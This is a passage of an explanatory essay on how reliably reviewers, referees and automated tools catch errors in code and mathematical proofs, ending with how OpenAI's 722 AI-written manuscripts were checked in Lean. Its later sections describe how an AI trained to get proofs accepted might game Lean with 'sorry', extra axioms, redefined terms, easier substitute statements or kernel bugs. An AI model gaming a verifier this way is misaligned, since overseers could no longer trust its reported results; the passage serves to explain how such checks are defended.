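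Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which they asked 159 developers to build part of a small web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. They told everyone to pay attention to security. Each working solution earned a point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The averages were 1.8 points without AI, 2.1 with the free version and 2.3 with the paid version, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. About 19% of the AI users' solutions stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those written without AI. But in every group, more than 90% of solutions didn't verify that a request really came from the user it appeared to come from.

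So the claim that AI help makes code less secure has not held up well. Studies have found misplaced confidence more consistently, though it doesn't seem to depend on AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers complete one security-related task with Copilot and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But none of the solutions the researchers assessed was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the participants knew that security would count.

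After each task, the developers rated whether they had solved it securely. Only eight of the 44 said their solution was not secure when they worked alone, and three of the 44 said so when they worked with Copilot, a difference that could be chance. Just two developers deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot. One of them asked it to review the finished code for security, got advice that would have helped with a real flaw, and ended the task without acting on it.

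Mousavi and colleagues later reopened the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code to follow good security practice. It corrected 13 of 14 cases where the code allowed an outdated encryption protocol, but only 42% of the cases where the code didn't check that it had connected to the right server. In a similar test of other models, *Broken by Default* (2026) gave 89 programs with mathematically proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the flaws. Like the human reviewers in the 2022 experiment, they often missed problems that they could recognise when asked. Because all 89 programs were flawed, the result doesn't show how often the models would raise a false alarm about sound code.

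AI assistants may also change when developers think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and observed them working with AI. It found that they shifted their attention to security from writing code to reviewing it. If that is typical, security now depends more on review, where people who aren't thinking about security miss most of the flaws.

### How many flaws there are to find

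A low detection rate matters more when the code is wrong more often. Published flaw rates for AI-written code range from about 12% to 45%, largely because the studies measure different things.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) summarises two of the best-known studies. Pearce and colleagues found flaws in about 40% of 1,689 programs written by Copilot, but they had built the tasks around the most dangerous known weaknesses, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary code has flaws. Fu and colleagues examined Copilot-written snippets in public projects and detected weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) reports a scan of 7,703 public files whose comments credited an AI tool. The files were collected in February 2024 and came mostly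 from ChatGPT, and 12.1% of them had at least one weakness that the scanner detected. The 45% figure comes from a test of AI-written samples, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), in which newer and larger models did no better than older ones.

Andročec's own experiment used much more recent tools. He had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each build 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Scanners reported 6,721 findings in the 400 applications, or about 17 each. Many were minor, and nobody confirmed that any could be exploited, so the total is not a count of real flaws. The added paragraph cut findings by about a third with both tools. It also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that the applications relied on, which somebody would also have to check.

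It is still uncertain whether people write more secure code than AI does. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared more than 500,000 samples and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI-written code, while the human-written code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. But Mousavi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Copilot was given the situations where human programmers had introduced known vulnerabilities, and it repeated the mistake only about a third of the time. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that direct comparisons of security are still few and narrow.

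Many of these rates rely on automatic scanners, which count only the flaws they can recognise. Most scanners would probably miss the unchecked number from the 2021 experiment, because the code looks fine unless you know what the number is for. Such misses could make the reported share of flawed code too low, although false alarms push it up.

### Flaws that survived for years in public code

A reviewer in an experiment sees the code once, for a few minutes, whereas anyone can read popular open-source code for years. Many people hope this will expose its bugs, as in the programmer Eric Raymond's saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

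The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011, OpenSSL's developers accepted a contributor's change that let two connected computers confirm that the connection was still alive. The new code relied on the length stated in an incoming message without comparing it with the message's real length, so a server could send out pieces of its private memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys. The contributor and the OpenSSL developer who reviewed the change both missed the problem. The flaw reached users in March 2012 and remained until April 2014, by which time a Google researcher and the Finnish security company Codenomicon had found it independently. In the 2021 experiment, four in five reviewers at first missed a similar flaw, a number that the code didn't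 check.

Two years is not unusually long for a vulnerability to go unrepaired. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how long vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects lasted, from when they were introduced to when they were repaired. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* gives the average as four years, with about two for Chromium and about seven for OpenSSL.

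Ordinary bugs seem to surface sooner than security flaws. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to the changes that introduced them. Most were not security flaws. They lasted 2.1 years on average, and the oldest lasted 20.7. A few very old bugs pull that average up. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives a median of 0.7 years and reports that people found 86.5% of the bugs within five years. The projects and methods differ, but one would expect such a gap, because an ordinary bug makes a program misbehave until its users complain, while a security flaw may cause no trouble until somebody looks for it.

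All these figures leave out the flaws that nobody has found yet, some of which are older than any in the data. But even slow discovery can eventually make software more secure. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD, an operating system known for its emphasis on security, over 22 years and found that it became less vulnerable as it aged.

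Extra readers help less than Raymond's saying suggests if each has only a small chance of noticing the flaw. Suppose ten people read the code from the 2022 experiment in the ordinary way, each with a 3% chance of spotting the password in the log. If their chances were independent, all ten would miss it 74% of the time. Three readers who were looking for security problems, each with a 46% chance, would all miss it only about 16% of the time. In practice, reviewers tend to have the same habits and gaps in knowledge, so they are more likely to all miss the flaw than these figures suggest.

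In 2026 AI systems began to find flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that these vulnerabilities included a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic's statement that every human reviewer and every fuzzer (a tool that tests a program with huge numbers of unusual inputs) had missed the FFmpeg flaw.

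The search that found the OpenBSD bug took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. For much of those 27 years, a comparable search by human experts would have cost far more, so we can't infer much from the low price about what people could have afforded earlier. But the code was public throughout, and a specialist who had read the right lines with the right question in mind could have found the bug. Nobody can work out a detection rate from such cases, because there is no record of how many people read those lines or what they were looking for. The cases do show that code isn't necessarily sound just because it has been public and heavily used for decades.

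Smaller projects have had similar results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, said in February 2026 that the project had fixed more than 100 problems reported by AI tools. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), some were of kinds that conventional scanners could not look for. Stenberg added that the AI tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix" what they report.

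## How carefully mathematicians check written proofs

A written proof ought to be easier to check than most other outputs, because the reader needs no laboratory or data and each step should follow from earlier steps or from results others have already proved. But authors leave out steps they expect a specialist to fill in and cite other papers for much of what they rely on. A reader who wants to check everything has to reconstruct the missing steps, which can take weeks for a single paper.

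### What referees do

When a mathematician submits a paper to a journal, the editor usually sends it to a single referee. At top journals, according to the sociologist Greiffenhagen (2023), editors first ask senior experts for a "quick opinion" on whether the result is important, and order a full review only if the answer is encouraging. The full review is mainly a check of correctness. Journals adopted quick opinions because submissions were increasing and proofs are slow to check. Papers that fail at this stage go back to their authors without anyone having checked their proofs.

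The full review does not guarantee that a paper is correct either. According to *Accepted proofs* (2023), an essay on how mathematicians come to accept a proof, a referee owes the journal "a good, serious effort to verify the details". A referee who has seen similar arguments before may look only at the details most likely to cause trouble. Many referees who find problems tell the editor that they don't need to see the revision, so the corrections may go unchecked.

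Some mathematicians are harsher. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed, according to Fukui (2026), *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of proof-checking by a psychiatrist who works with Lean. That is one insider's opinion rather than a count. Studies of refereeing do agree that referees generally don't read papers line by line, but these studies rely largely on interviews and don't give a coverage figure to compare with the 68% of changes that people reviewed at the software company.

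Refereeing caught a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, and William Thurston recalled in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that experts soon believed it because of its main ideas, long before they could check the details. Nick Katz's questions during refereeing exposed the gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took about a year to repair. The experts were right that the approach would work, but the proof they believed was incomplete. Very few papers get this much attention from such good readers.

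Even extensive checking may not settle whether a proof is correct. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a major problem in number theory. *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* quotes an estimate that mathematicians spent more than 30 researcher-years checking it. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in 2018, Mochizuki rejected their reading, and his own institute's journal published the proof in 2021. Most mathematicians still don't accept it.

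### Experiments with short proofs

Refereeing records can't show how many errors referees miss, so researchers have given mathematicians short arguments to judge. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Participants who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

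The researchers also gave the people who had accepted the argument a reason that others had raised for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. So people disagreed partly because they differed over how much justification a proof needs, not only because some had overlooked a flaw. Two careful readers who differ in this way can carry out the same check and reach opposite verdicts.

Disagreement about whether a proof is valid may be unusual. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. They disagreed about two others, one relying on a picture and one on a computer, but regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might see them differently.

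That is good evidence that mathematicians share a standard for ordinary proofs. We can infer little from it about the detection rate, because agreement is as weak a measure here as it was for the NeurIPS committees. The logician Benedikt Löwe, cited by Fukui, makes the same point about referees of mathematics papers.

Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of new undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged short proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines, apparently to work out why one followed from the other, but they still sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was valid.

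In an older study, Annie and John Selden asked eight undergraduate mathematics students to judge four student-written arguments for one theorem. At first, 46% of their judgements were correct, about as many as guessing would give. By the end of an interview that made them reread and reconsider the arguments, 81% were correct. Eight students are too few to give a reliable rate, but the improvement resembles the one in the code-review experiment, where people found far more security flaws when asked to look for them.

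### Wrong proofs that mathematicians accepted

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Every such map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that region aside, coloured the rest of the map, and tried to put the region back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of regions that used only those two.

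With five neighbours, the argument can require two swaps, and Kempe assumed that he could always make both. Mathematicians accepted his proof for 11 years, until Percy Heawood published a map in 1890 on which, after the first swap, the second no longer works. Heawood also showed that Kempe's method does prove that five colours are enough. The four-colour theorem is true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976.

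Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, found serious errors in two of his own papers. The first was in work from the early 1990s that several groups had studied in seminars and used in their research. By his account, he discovered it only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A key lemma (an intermediate result) was false as stated. Voevodsky then proved a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications.

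The other error was in a well-known paper that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov wrote in 1989. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that its main result was false, but did not show where the proof went wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered and dismissed a similar objection, and Voevodsky kept believing the result until 2013. According to Fukui's summary, Voevodsky's explanation was that the errors survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Voevodsky concluded that only computers could guarantee correctness on a large scale, and spent his last years working on foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

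Sometimes the problem affects a whole field. From the 1880s to the 1930s, the Italian school of algebraic geometry proved deep theorems on foundations that later mathematicians judged unsound. Some of its claims were false. For example, Francesco Severi took a certain family of objects to be finite-dimensional, but David Mumford proved that it could be infinite-dimensional. Oscar Zariski and André Weil rebuilt the subject on firmer foundations.

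### An error that Lean exposed

Known cases don't reliably show how common errors are, because they include only the errors somebody found. Formalisation is a less selective test, because a mathematician can choose a paper that nobody suspects and try to prove every step in Lean.

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, checked a published result almost by accident. The two Higgs doublet model adds a second set of Higgs fields to the standard theory of particle physics. Its potential gives the energy for every possible value of the Higgs fields, and it is stable if the energy can't fall without limit. In 2006 Maniatis and colleagues published a condition for stability, which became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith was adding basic results to Physlib, a library of physics in Lean, and chose their paper partly because he thought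 it was probably correct.

The paper's argument separates the overall size of the fields, K, from their direction, k, a vector of length at most 1. The potential is then

V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ depend on the direction and on the model's parameters. The 2006 condition required that, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This does give the energy a lowest value in each direction, because a positive K² term outweighs the other term once K is large. If J₂ is negative, the lowest value is −J₂²/(4J₄).

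The condition doesn't rule out these lowest values getting lower and lower from one direction to the next. Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². In directions with k₁ = cos θ and k₂ = −sin θ, where θ is a small angle, the lowest energy is about −100 at θ = 0.1 and about −10,000 at θ = 0.01, and it keeps falling as θ shrinks. At θ = 0 the energy is zero. The potential passes the test because every direction has a lowest value, but it has no lowest value overall.

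Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that this potential is unstable and satisfies the condition, so the paper's main stability theorem is false. He and others wrote and checked the formal statements without extensive help from AI, which makes it less likely that he refuted something the 2006 paper never claimed. He expects little damage to later work, because many physicists use only the J₄ part of the analysis, which is unaffected, and the error concerns only potentials on the border between stable and unstable.

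He also notes that this was one of the first physics papers anyone had tried to formalise, and worries that many others contain similar errors. One failure among a handful of attempts is a reason to look further, but it is too little evidence to estimate an error rate. Other published work has passed the same test. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that an AI system formalised two proofs by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The first had won Viazovska a Fields Medal, so people had probably read both unusually carefully.

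### What automated scans have found

AI systems can now search thousands of papers for errors, but the number of errors they flag means little until somebody checks whether they are real. In one test outside mathematics, described in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), a model flagged "clear errors" in almost every article. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a better procedure, in which experts checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI tool had flagged in machine-learning papers and confirmed 83.2% of them.

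*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports a scan for errors in papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post their work, usually before a journal has accepted it. The reported share with errors ranged from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview. None of these rates is usable, because Rivin describes no systematic human check of the flagged errors and the paper's figures conflict. The examples suggest a check was necessary. The system flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, but in four of them it also marked its own attempt at the mathematics as wrong. The paper gives the error rate for category theory as 6.1% in one place and 0% in another, and the number of papers analysed as over 37,000 in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion.

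Google DeepMind's scan is more rigorous in one respect, because Lean checks every refutation. In December 2026 the company released Formal Papers, a collection of papers that its Gemini 4 model had translated into Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026), an outside report, puts the collection at 27,939 papers. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), reports that 1,109 of them, about 4%, have a record of "refuted key results".

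In one example, a paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a certain function reaches its minimum. The AI produced a function that gets ever closer to zero without reaching it, then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorem.

The 4% isn't an error rate either. Lean confirms that the AI refuted the statement it wrote down, which may differ from the one in the paper. Some of the formal work also depends on "megatheorems", known results that the AI assumed without proof and may have stated wrongly. AI agents reviewed the records, and 新智元 reports that the original authors had not been contacted. According to the notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, people still need to check whether the formal statements are faithful to the originals.

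The most useful figures come from a scan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from arXiv papers and searched for counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes the scan in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
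| Clear intent, but a gap in the literal wording | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger says that each counterexample was verified, but not whether a person or a model did it. A proposed counterexample is at least quick to check. The method finds only false theorems, so it would have missed the error in Kempe's proof, since the theorem was true. The papers were recent manuscripts, many not yet refereed, so the 6% doesn't apply to published journal articles.

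Gehrunger thinks the drop to 1.5% probably happened because authors ran an AI check and fixed their mistakes before posting. He adds that more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in such arguments. The 1.5% amounts to two papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The best-validated AI reports of mistakes in published papers come from a very small sample. Castillo-Ramirez (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026) used AI to check a few dozen papers in his areas of interest. It reported mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. Some of the reports were counterexamples to stated theorems. He did not choose the papers at random, and he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

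Measuring what an AI checker misses requires papers with known errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected papers whose authors had later posted corrections. False alarms still can't be counted exactly, because a flag that matches no correction may be a real error that the author never noticed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, notes that models also tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, partly because both may involve only a couple of symbols.

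Together, the scans make it likely that false statements are common in mathematical papers and that most are easy to repair. They don't yet give a reliable estimate of how common serious errors are in refereed work.

### Whether reuse finds the errors that matter

Many mathematicians would say that refereeing was never meant to catch every error. In Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), publication is often only the first step towards acceptance, and a result becomes established if it holds up over time and other mathematicians use it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that confidence in a theorem comes from people reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. If so, someone should find an important error sooner or later, when a student asks why a step holds or a consequence contradicts a known result. Thurston also thought the process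 worked pretty well on the whole.

The historical cases partly support this. The error in Voevodsky's lemma was found when he taught it to someone who checked every step. Much of the mathematics could also be kept despite the errors in its proofs, since the four-colour theorem was true and a weaker lemma was enough for Voevodsky's applications.

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove observe that mathematicians refer to results in the literature without checking the proofs in detail. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* explains that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so researchers rely on people they know and journals they trust. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012) adds that applying a theorem can require quite different knowledge from following its proof. A hundred papers may therefore cite a theorem without anyone new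 reading its proof, and if the proof is flawed, all of those papers may be flawed too.

Mathematicians may discover that a theorem is false when using it leads to a contradiction, but using a true theorem can't expose a flaw in its proof. Applying the four-colour theorem, which is true, would never have exposed Kempe's mistake, so somebody had to read his proof to find it. False results can also survive heavy use. Several groups worked with Voevodsky's lemma for years without reaching a contradiction, and physicists cited the 2006 Higgs paper for two decades while mostly relying on the parts that were right.

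The paper by Kapranov and Voevodsky is the hardest to reconcile with the mathematicians' answer. It was well known, its main result was false, and a specialist had said so publicly, but one of its authors remained unconvinced for 15 years. Replying that the error can't have mattered much because so little went wrong would make the mathematicians' claim almost impossible to test, since any error that stayed hidden long enough would count as unimportant.

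Errors that specialists find may also remain unknown to everyone else. Castillo-Ramirez reports that journals rarely publish corrections and that many known mistakes are never written down. When he checked a 2023 paper of his own, the AI found a mistake in the proof of one theorem. His co-author had pointed out the same mistake to him months earlier.

The delay is the main problem for the verifiability reply. People took from about 7 to more than 20 years to find the errors described here. Mathematicians can often tolerate such a delay, because they can repair a theorem and the work that depends on it. But a company that adopts an encryption scheme because an AI wrote a proof of its security needs to know whether the proof is right before it sends any secrets.

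## What was checked in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems. A model it had not released produced all the manuscripts, and many came with Lean code. Lean can check every step of a formal proof as soon as it is written, so nobody has to wait years for a careful reader to check it.

According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another proves that a whole vertical strip of the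 plane contains none of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Nobody had excluded these zeros from any such strip before.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs in the first few days, which they call normal for research at this level.

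The three withdrawals came from one mistake. Other manuscripts in the release also depend on each other. One 62-page manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the release, so checking the theorem requires checking those results too.

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. OpenAI had warned in its release notes that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer-science results, quotes these notes.

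### How much of the release has Lean code

Published figures for the share with Lean code are 42% and 45%, and they count different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October | Manuscripts whose top-line result has a Lean formalisation | 300 of 719 (42%) |
| Xena, November | Papers that came with some Lean code | about 45% of 722 |
| Xena, November | Theorems with Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem | about 38 of 290 (13%) |

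OpenAI's count comes from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. The total is 719 because it excludes the three withdrawn manuscripts. The other two counts come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, an Imperial College London mathematician who has promoted Lean for years. The 45% includes any paper with Lean code, whatever the code proves.

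The counts don't quite match. If about 38 of the 290 theorems have code that leaves out the main result, about 252 have code that includes it, fewer than OpenAI's count of 300. None of these sources explains the difference. There are nearly two manuscripts for each problem, so a count of manuscripts and a count of theorems could differ without either being wrong.

OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the paper, not that it always covered the main theorem. Xena suspects that OpenAI published while some formalisations were incomplete. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is the manuscript's Corollary 5.4, which would be an achievement in itself but isn't the conjecture. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for another manuscript,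 on the homotopy hypothesis, also leaves out the main theorem.

A reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper therefore needs to know what Lean checked. Xena sets out four questions to ask, especially when an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

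### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof, and it will accept any statement that makes grammatical sense, including a false one. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An inexperienced author might write it in Lean as:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

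This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, even though it compiles and looks right. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the statement becomes 0 + 0 ≠ 0. Ruling out the case where all three are 0 would not be enough, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement needs the condition that a and b are both positive.

This mistake would soon be noticed, because the statement is false and Lean would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author required positive numbers but accidentally limited n to multiples of 4. The resulting statement would be true, and it follows from an argument that Fermat wrote down in the seventeenth century. Lean would accept the proof with no indication that most of the theorem was missing.

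A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily. For example, according to Leech and colleagues, the Lean statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whose contents human experts have checked. The statement is therefore unlikely to be wrong. Someone outside OpenAI has also rerun the check.

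It is much harder when Mathlib doesn't yet contain the ideas the theorem uses. Somebody then has to define them, and a mistake in a definition changes the theorem just as a mistake in the statement does. Xena gives two examples from outside OpenAI's release. One is the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. A proposed Lean version needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

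The other example, the classification of finite simple groups, does have a proof. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as some infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom has formalised the proof. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

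He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is strong evidence that nothing is missing from the list, because if a faulty definition had left off one of the sporadic groups, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. It is weaker evidence that nothing extra got in, because the theorem would still be true, though less informative, if a faulty definition let in too many groups.

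On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Ten days after the release, seven experts in formalisation wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that many of the pairs of papers and code "diverge in subtle or significant ways", but they gave no count. The roughly 38 theorems whose code omits the main result would fit that description. These omissions are a reason to read the code before relying on it, but not a reason to think the missing theorems are false.

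### Whether the code compiles

Compiling the code makes Lean check the proof. This takes a moment on a laptop for a short file, but AI systems can write proofs too large for most computers to check.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, runs to 13 million lines, which Claude wrote in 11 days. Anthropic asked Buzzard, one of the best-known Lean users in the world, to look at it. As Xena recounts, he put the code in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. Few other people will run a check that needs more memory than Buzzard's own computer has.

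Code that compiled last month may also fail today, because Lean keeps changing. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that when a website written by an AI model checked its own 26 Lean files against Xena's questions on 19 November, two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The mathematics was sound, and small repairs fixed both files. But only one of the 25 sets of instructions for checking the files recorded which version of Lean to use, so a reader who followed the others could have seen errors and wrongly concluded that a proof had failed.

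### Whether the code proves what it states

Lean code can compile without proving its headline theorem. An author can write "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a gap with a warning, so that work can continue on the rest. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean takes as true without proof, and in the extreme case that axiom is the theorem itself. Less obviously, an author can mislead readers by redefining a familiar term in the supporting files, so that the headline theorem reads correctly but means something else.

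Lean can list the axioms that a theorem relies on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three, so a fourth is a reason to look closer. Even this list needs some interpretation. When Artificial Wasteland reran its unedited files, eight theorems relied on an axiom that the site's pages said they didn't use. A new version of Lean proved a basic fact about whole numbers differently, using one of the three standard axioms. The theorems were still true, but the site's description of their axioms was out of date.

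How much of this checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The official guidance, *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or exploit bugs. It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted may find a way to do so without proving anything, and a user can't tell in advance whether it has.

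For such proofs, the guidance recommends a tool called comparator. It takes a challenge file, which contains the theorem to be proved, and a solution file, which contains the code that is supposed to prove it. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then checks whether the solution proves that theorem from those axioms. It can also run a second checker written separately from Lean's own.

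Comparator protects people best if a person writes the challenge before the AI starts work, because the AI then can't swap the problem for an easier one. If an AI writes both files, comparator confirms only that they agree, and somebody still has to read the challenge. OpenAI prepared code for comparator, and the Lean file for Lech's conjecture is in a folder of comparator challenges. Reading that file showed that it contained Corollary 5.4 instead.

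### Bugs in Lean itself

All of this relies on Lean's kernel, which checks each step of a proof. In the summer of 2026, researchers found three soundness bugs, which are flaws that let the kernel accept an invalid proof. One such bug is enough to make every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction.

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits its discovery to Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean files can contain programs that run during checking and build parts of a proof, and a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a contradiction. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible, so the bug made little practical difference. Comparator was not vulnerable to it.

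The bug they fixed on 28 July was worse, because a proof could exploit it even when checked with comparator. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Ramana Kumar found that the kernel skipped part of its checking for certain complicated definitions. The separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this flaw but had a different one, since fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

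In September the security company Trail of Bits reported another bug in Lean. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny bogus proof of the theorem with the blue marks that Lean displays beside proofs it has checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next one.

A mathematician is very unlikely to trigger bugs like the July ones by accident, because doing so takes code written for that purpose. None of these sources reports that any of OpenAI's proofs triggered such a bug. Still, Hulin's discovery shows that AI models can help find them, so it is reasonable to ask about them when an AI has written the proof.

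Running several checkers helps against ordinary mistakes, because two programs written by different people are unlikely to go wrong on the same proof by chance. Kumar's double exploit shows why this is weaker protection against someone trying to cheat, who can look for a flaw in each checker, though each added checker means one more flaw to find. According to Artificial Wasteland, Lean now includes a command that checks a proof with the official kernel, a stricter replay of it, and four other kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction. All six accepted the site's 26 files.

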